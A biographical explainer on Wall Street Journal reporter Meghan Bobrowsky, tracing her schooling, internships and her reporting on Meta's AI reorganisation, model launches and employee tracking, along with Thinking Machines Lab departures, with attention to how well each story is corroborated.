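# Meghan Bobrowsky, technology reporter at The Wall Street Journal

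## Who is Meghan Bobrowsky, and how did she come to cover AI companies?

Meghan Bobrowsky is a technology reporter at The Wall Street Journal. She joined the paper in San Francisco in September 2021, and in December 2024 it assigned her to cover Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In *Inside Meta’s Big AI Pivot*, a Journal podcast episode of 28 April 2026, she discussed the company's turn towards artificial intelligence and what it meant for Meta's employees.

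Her first newspaper was The Hub, the student paper at Davis High School, near Sacramento. Most of the public detail about her schooling comes from the Claremont Courier's *Dynamic journalism duo follow each others footsteps*, a profile of two student interns at a local newspaper in southern California. She became interested in journalism through a class at Davis High and a summer workshop. As a senior she won the Journalist of the Year award from the Journalism Education Association, an American body for journalism teachers. The Courier described the award as honouring the nation's top high school news writer and placed her win one year after the 2016 award, which makes it 2017. The Courier is the source for both the prize and the date.

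She then went to Scripps College, one of five neighbouring undergraduate colleges in Claremont, where she gave politics as her major in her first year. None of the five offered a journalism major. She instead worked on The Student Life, the Claremont Colleges' shared student newspaper, and was its life and style editor by the time the Courier took her on as an intern. The profile is undated, but its account of her first year at Scripps places it in the first half of 2018.

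At the time, Bobrowsky liked investigative stories about budgets and money, and she had applied for summer internships in video journalism. She told the Claremont Courier that she ideally wanted work that combined video and print. Technology was not among the interests she described. She later worked in both video and print at The Student Life, where her posts included video editor, managing editor and editor-in-chief.

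Bobrowsky got the rest of her training in professional newsrooms. Cal Press, an organisation that has funded internships at California newspapers since 1995, lists her as one of its four interns for 2019, placed at The Sacramento Bee. *WSJ hires Bobrowsky as tech reporter* (Ahmed, 2021) lists other internships, without dates, at the San Francisco Chronicle, the Miami Herald, the Philadelphia Inquirer, CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation that covers California's politics and policy, and Index on Censorship, a London-based free-expression group that publishes a magazine. She also wrote for The Davis Enterprise, a local newspaper in Davis.

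Bobrowsky got into technology reporting through the Journal, where she was a technology news intern before the paper hired her as a technology reporter in San Francisco, Ahmed reported on 16 September 2021 for Talking Biz News, a website that covers the business press. She had graduated from Scripps by then. The announcement didn't name a particular company for her to cover, and she stayed on the technology staff for a little over three years before the Journal assigned her to cover Meta.

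Talking Biz News also reported that move, on 9 December 2024. Roush (2024), in *WSJ taps Bobrowsky to cover Meta*, was specific about the assignment but identified Meta only as Facebook's parent company and did not mention AI. Roush's account of Bobrowsky's earlier career repeats Ahmed's almost word for word, so the two notices amount to one source for the undated internships.

Bobrowsky's work covering Meta came to involve a lot of AI reporting because the company made the technology a large part of its business. By the time of the April 2026 podcast, Meta was recruiting aggressively for AI talent, building AI into its employees' daily work and developing an AI agent to help its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The week before, it had also announced that it would cut its global workforce by 10%.

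## What has she reported about Meta and its AI work?

Bobrowsky had been covering Meta for about five months when trouble with the company's AI models became public. Meta had delayed releasing Behemoth, its flagship language model, because engineers were struggling to improve it significantly, according to *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a start-up that supplies data for training AI, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

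By August 2025 Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers and then paused hiring, which it called "basic organisational planning", according to Dawn's *Meta freezes AI hiring, calls it ‘basic organisational planning’* (2025). The Journal broke the news of the freeze. It also reported that Meta had split its AI staff into four teams, according to Verdict's *Meta suspends AI hiring amid structural reorganisation*. Three worked on products, infrastructure and long-term research, and the fourth, TBD Lab, was an experimental group working on superintelligence. Meta had disbanded the team behind Llama, its earlier family of language models, after the latest versions fell short of expectations.

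### TBD Lab, September 2025

Bobrowsky wrote about TBD Lab in September 2025. Its staff worked in an area with separate badge access, and Meta hid their names from the company's organisation chart. She also reported that people were already leaving.

Departures are easier for outsiders to check than a badge system or an internal chart, because they tend to become public. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, reported that several key figures left after Wang arrived. The best known was Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI research since 2013 and then had to report to Wang. LeCun left at the end of 2025 to launch a start-up, and told the Financial Times that Wang "learns fast" but had "no experience with research".

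LeCun's later exit is consistent with the instability Bobrowsky described, but it doesn't confirm the specific departures she reported. People were also still joining Meta, including Andrew Tulloch, who came from Thinking Machines Lab, the AI start-up led by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati.

### Mango and Avocado, December 2025

In December 2025 Bobrowsky had a scoop on two models that Meta had not yet announced. One was Mango, which was to generate images and video, and the other was Avocado, a large language model, the kind of system that powers chatbots. Meta planned to release both in the first half of 2026. The AI news site Ben's Bites lists her byline on its entry for the story, *Meta is developing a new image and video-focused AI model codenamed Mango*.

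Wang described the models at an internal question-and-answer session with Chris Cox, Meta's head of product, according to The Decoder's *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026*. He told staff that Avocado was meant to be especially good at programming. Meta was also researching "world models", systems that learn about their surroundings from visual information. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Readies New AI Models to Take On OpenAI and Google* attributed the Journal's report to people familiar with the matter. Together, these accounts suggest that unnamed sources passed on what Wang had told employees.

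The story was therefore a report of Meta's plans, and the company's releases in 2026 matched most of it. On 8 April Meta released Muse Spark, a language model that Wang's team had built over nine months under the code name Avocado, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). According to a Reuters report, carried as Business Standard's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, first AI model from superintelligence team* (2026), Avocado was instead Meta's internal name for a series of models, of which Muse Spark was the first. On either account, Avocado arrived almost three months before the deadline given in the story.

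Meta acknowledged to Axios that Muse Spark trailed existing models at coding, and a company executive said it did not set a new state of the art. *Life After Llama*, an analysis of the release, rated the model among the leaders on some health tests and some tests that mix text with images, but found it behind in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps. Bobrowsky had reported what Wang wanted Avocado to be good at, so the shortfall reflects more on the model than on her reporting.

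Meta narrowed the gap with its rivals when it released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July. The company said the update beat Google's latest Gemini model on coding and reasoning tests. Weiss (2026) pointed out in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that it still lagged behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models on one coding measure. Zuckerberg reserved the phrase "our first frontier model" for a later system, Muse Wonder, when Meta (2026) published its third-quarter results.

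Meta released Muse Image on 7 July 2026, a week after Mango's target date. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Mango was the model's original code name. Muse Image was the superintelligence division's first image generator, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026).

Accounts conflict on whether Meta also released the planned video model. Weiss wrote that Meta released a second model, Muse Video, on the same day. But The Next Web's *Meta debuts Muse Image, its first AI image model* described the video model as still in development and expected in the coming months. Meta's summary of the launch mentioned only image generation, which fits The Next Web's version better. Either way, the division had not released a video generator by the end of June.

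### Instagram Reels, January 2026

In a January 2026 story on Meta's advertising business, Bobrowsky reported that revenue from Reels, Instagram's short-video feature, had reached a yearly rate of about $50 billion. That rate scales up revenue from a recent, shorter period to 12 months, so Reels may not yet have earned $50 billion in a calendar year.

At the rate Bobrowsky reported, Reels would bring in nearly as much in a year as all of Meta did in the third quarter of 2025, when the company reported revenue of $51.2 billion.

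Advertising also pays for Meta's AI work. Ads make up nearly 98% of the company's revenue, AFP reported in The Straits Times, and Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI in 2026, almost twice as much as the year before. Reels revenue of $50 billion would cover about a third of that spending, before subtracting the cost of running Reels.

Meta's revenue kept growing after the story. In the third quarter of 2026 it rose 26% from a year earlier, to $64.6 billion, but costs and expenses rose 68% and operating income fell 37%. Those totals cover the whole company, so they don't show whether the figure for Reels was correct.

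### The applied AI engineering memo, March 2026

In March 2026 Bobrowsky was also first to report that Meta was setting up an applied AI engineering group in which a single manager could have as many as 50 employees. She said she had viewed the internal memo announcing the group.

Maher Saba, a vice president in Reality Labs (Meta's virtual-reality and smart-glasses division), would lead the group and report to chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth. The group would have two teams, according to The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*. One would build interfaces and tools, and the other would handle tasks, data collection and evaluations, which test what a model can do. Together they would supply a "data engine" to help the superintelligence division improve its models faster.

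Bobrowsky's first post about the story misstated where the group would sit within Meta, and she publicly corrected it. The group was to work closely with Wang's division but report to Bosworth, so the mistake was easy to make. The detail mattered because the reporting line determined which executive would control a new source of training data.

The memo was a stronger source than she'd had for Mango and Avocado, where she relied on people's accounts of a meeting. She could check names, reporting lines and numbers against Meta's own text. But a memo can only establish what managers intended, not whether the group would work as planned. Other reporters covered the story too, and eWeek's *Meta Builds New AI ‘Data Engine’ Teams to Train Smarter Models* drew on Business Insider as well as the Journal.

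The ratio of staff to managers got the most attention. Management specialists usually treat 25 employees per manager as the outer limit, according to Fortune (2026), and Meta was planning for up to 50. Companies adopt flat structures to speed up decisions by removing layers of management. André Spicer, the executive dean of Bayes Business School in London, told Fortune that Meta's plan was "going to end in tragedy."

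Later reporting confirmed that the group existed and described some of its work. Weiss wrote in July that Zuckerberg had created the unit in March and moved in engineers and developers to collect data, which some of them found mind-numbing. That matches the job the memo had given to the second team. Meta reshuffled about 7,000 employees in the spring of 2026, and AFP relayed similar complaints that staff had made anonymously to American news outlets. The Straits Times reported in a headline that Zuckerberg had admitted to "mistakes" in the shift of staff to AI. None of these accounts gives the number of people each manager ended up with, so Spicer's prediction about the ratio remains untested.

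### Andrew Bosworth and the tracking of employees, May 2026

Bobrowsky profiled Bosworth in May 2026, two months after the memo put him in charge of the new group. The profile also covered a petition workers had started against Meta's recording of their keystrokes to train AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.

AFP's report of 1 July, in The Straits Times, backs up both points and adds detail. Meta launched the programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, in April. The software captured clicks, keystrokes and browsing activity from employees in the United States so that agents could learn from how people do office work. Zuckerberg defended it to staff at an internal meeting, saying AI models learn "by watching really smart people do things". More than 1,600 employees signed the petition, and some compared the company to a "data extraction factory".

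AFP took the petition figure and the employees' complaints from other news reports, so those parts are not fully independent of the American press coverage that Bobrowsky was contributing to. The evidence for the programme itself is stronger, because a Meta spokesperson told AFP directly on 30 June that the company had designed it with privacy safeguards and was pausing it during an investigation.

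The pause had begun on 22 June, about a month after the profile. By then, private conversations and performance data had accidentally become accessible to all staff. The spokesperson said Meta had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data. The programme also risked trouble with European regulators because it picked up conversations between American employees and colleagues in Europe.

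The 10% staff reduction that Bobrowsky discussed on the Journal's podcast in April came to about 8,000 jobs, according to AFP. In August, Meta reportedly abandoned another restructuring built around AI, which would have cut thousands more jobs. It dropped the plan because the AI wasn't good enough, according to Shanklin (2026) in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*.

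## What has she reported about OpenAI and other AI companies, and with whom?

No known Journal story about OpenAI's leadership carries Bobrowsky's byline. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*, published after the board removed Altman in November 2023, credits Keach Hagey, Berber Jin and Deepa Seetharaman, with a contribution from Tom Dotan. No known coverage carries her name on the executive changes that Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) described in April, or on the August departures in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The Journal reported one of the August exits, that of chief revenue officer Denise Dresser, according to Fortune's *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* (2026), but Fortune did not name the reporter.

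OpenAI wasn't her beat in 2023 or 2026, but she may have helped with some of these stories. The Journal credits smaller contributions at the end of an article, as it did with Dotan's.

Her bylined stories come closest to covering OpenAI when they follow its former employees. Two are about Thinking Machines Lab, whose chief executive, Mira Murati, was OpenAI's interim chief executive after Altman's removal.

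### Thinking Machines Lab

In October 2025 Bobrowsky and Hagey reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, had left for Meta. He had turned Meta down a few months before. *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg had offered to buy the whole start-up and, when Murati refused, approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees. Tulloch was his main target, and Zuckerberg offered him a billion-dollar package whose final value depended on bonuses and the performance of Meta's stock.

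The terms Tulloch accepted in October may have differed from that offer. Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Tulloch departs for Meta, WSJ reports* (2025) reported his move but attributed the news to the Journal, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Bobrowsky reported on the start-up again in January 2026, when its chief technology officer and co-founder, Barret Zoph, left and rejoined OpenAI. According to a summary of the Journal's account in The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired*, Zoph and two others argued at a meeting with Murati that he should have more decision-making power. Murati asked why he hadn't been doing his job in recent months, and she fired him two days later.

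Zoph was asking for more authority about six months after he had moved, the previous July, to a technical role with fewer responsibilities. He told the Journal that managers commonly go back to individual technical work, and that he had contributed to several projects in the role.

The two sides also disagreed about why he was fired. Murati told employees in a statement that there were problems with his performance and conduct. Zoph said the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving". He said it had never cited performance or unethical conduct to him as a reason, and called any suggestion that it had "false and defamatory".

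Murati made her statement to employees, while Zoph's denial was about the reasons the company gave him, so the fact that she made it doesn't disprove his denial. It also doesn't show that her criticisms were fair.

A separate account makes Zoph's version of the timing more plausible. In *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation*, Woo and Palazzolo cite a person familiar with the matter who said Murati told staff she had fired Zoph for poor performance and for speaking with competitors. If that is right, the company believed he was talking to rivals before it dismissed him. He could have been planning to leave and also have lost Murati's confidence, so the timing alone doesn't show why she fired him.

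On 14 January, the same day Murati announced Zoph's exit, OpenAI announced that it was rehiring him. Other key employees also returned to OpenAI that week, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). The departures came at a bad time for Thinking Machines Lab, which was valued at $12 billion. Woo and Palazzolo's headline presented them as a test of whether investors would accept a valuation of $50 billion.

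### Arda, xAI and NeurIPS

In March 2026 Bobrowsky and Kate Clark reported on the funding of Arda, a start-up co-founded by Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief.

She began reporting on AI companies before she was assigned to Meta. In August 2024 she wrote about how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was drawing on his other businesses. Sharing resources can help a new company grow quickly, but it raises a question of fairness when the companies have different owners. Tesla's public shareholders, for example, didn't automatically own a stake in xAI.

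She also covered AI researchers as a group. In December 2025 she, Jin and Ben Cohen reported from NeurIPS, a major annual machine learning conference.

### Her co-authors

Hagey and Jin are the co-authors whose work overlaps most with these stories. Both were reporting on OpenAI by November 2023, and their story about Tulloch ran in August 2025. Two months later, Hagey and Bobrowsky reported his move from a start-up Hagey knew to the company Bobrowsky covered.

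Clark shared a byline with Bobrowsky on a story about start-up funding. Cohen also covers subjects other than AI for the Journal, and wrote a magazine article about Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. Hagey, Jin, Clark and Cohen each share only one of the bylines described here with Bobrowsky, too few to show that any of them is a regular partner.

### Her views on AI

No known interview, podcast or post contains Bobrowsky's own opinion on AI safety, risk or regulation.
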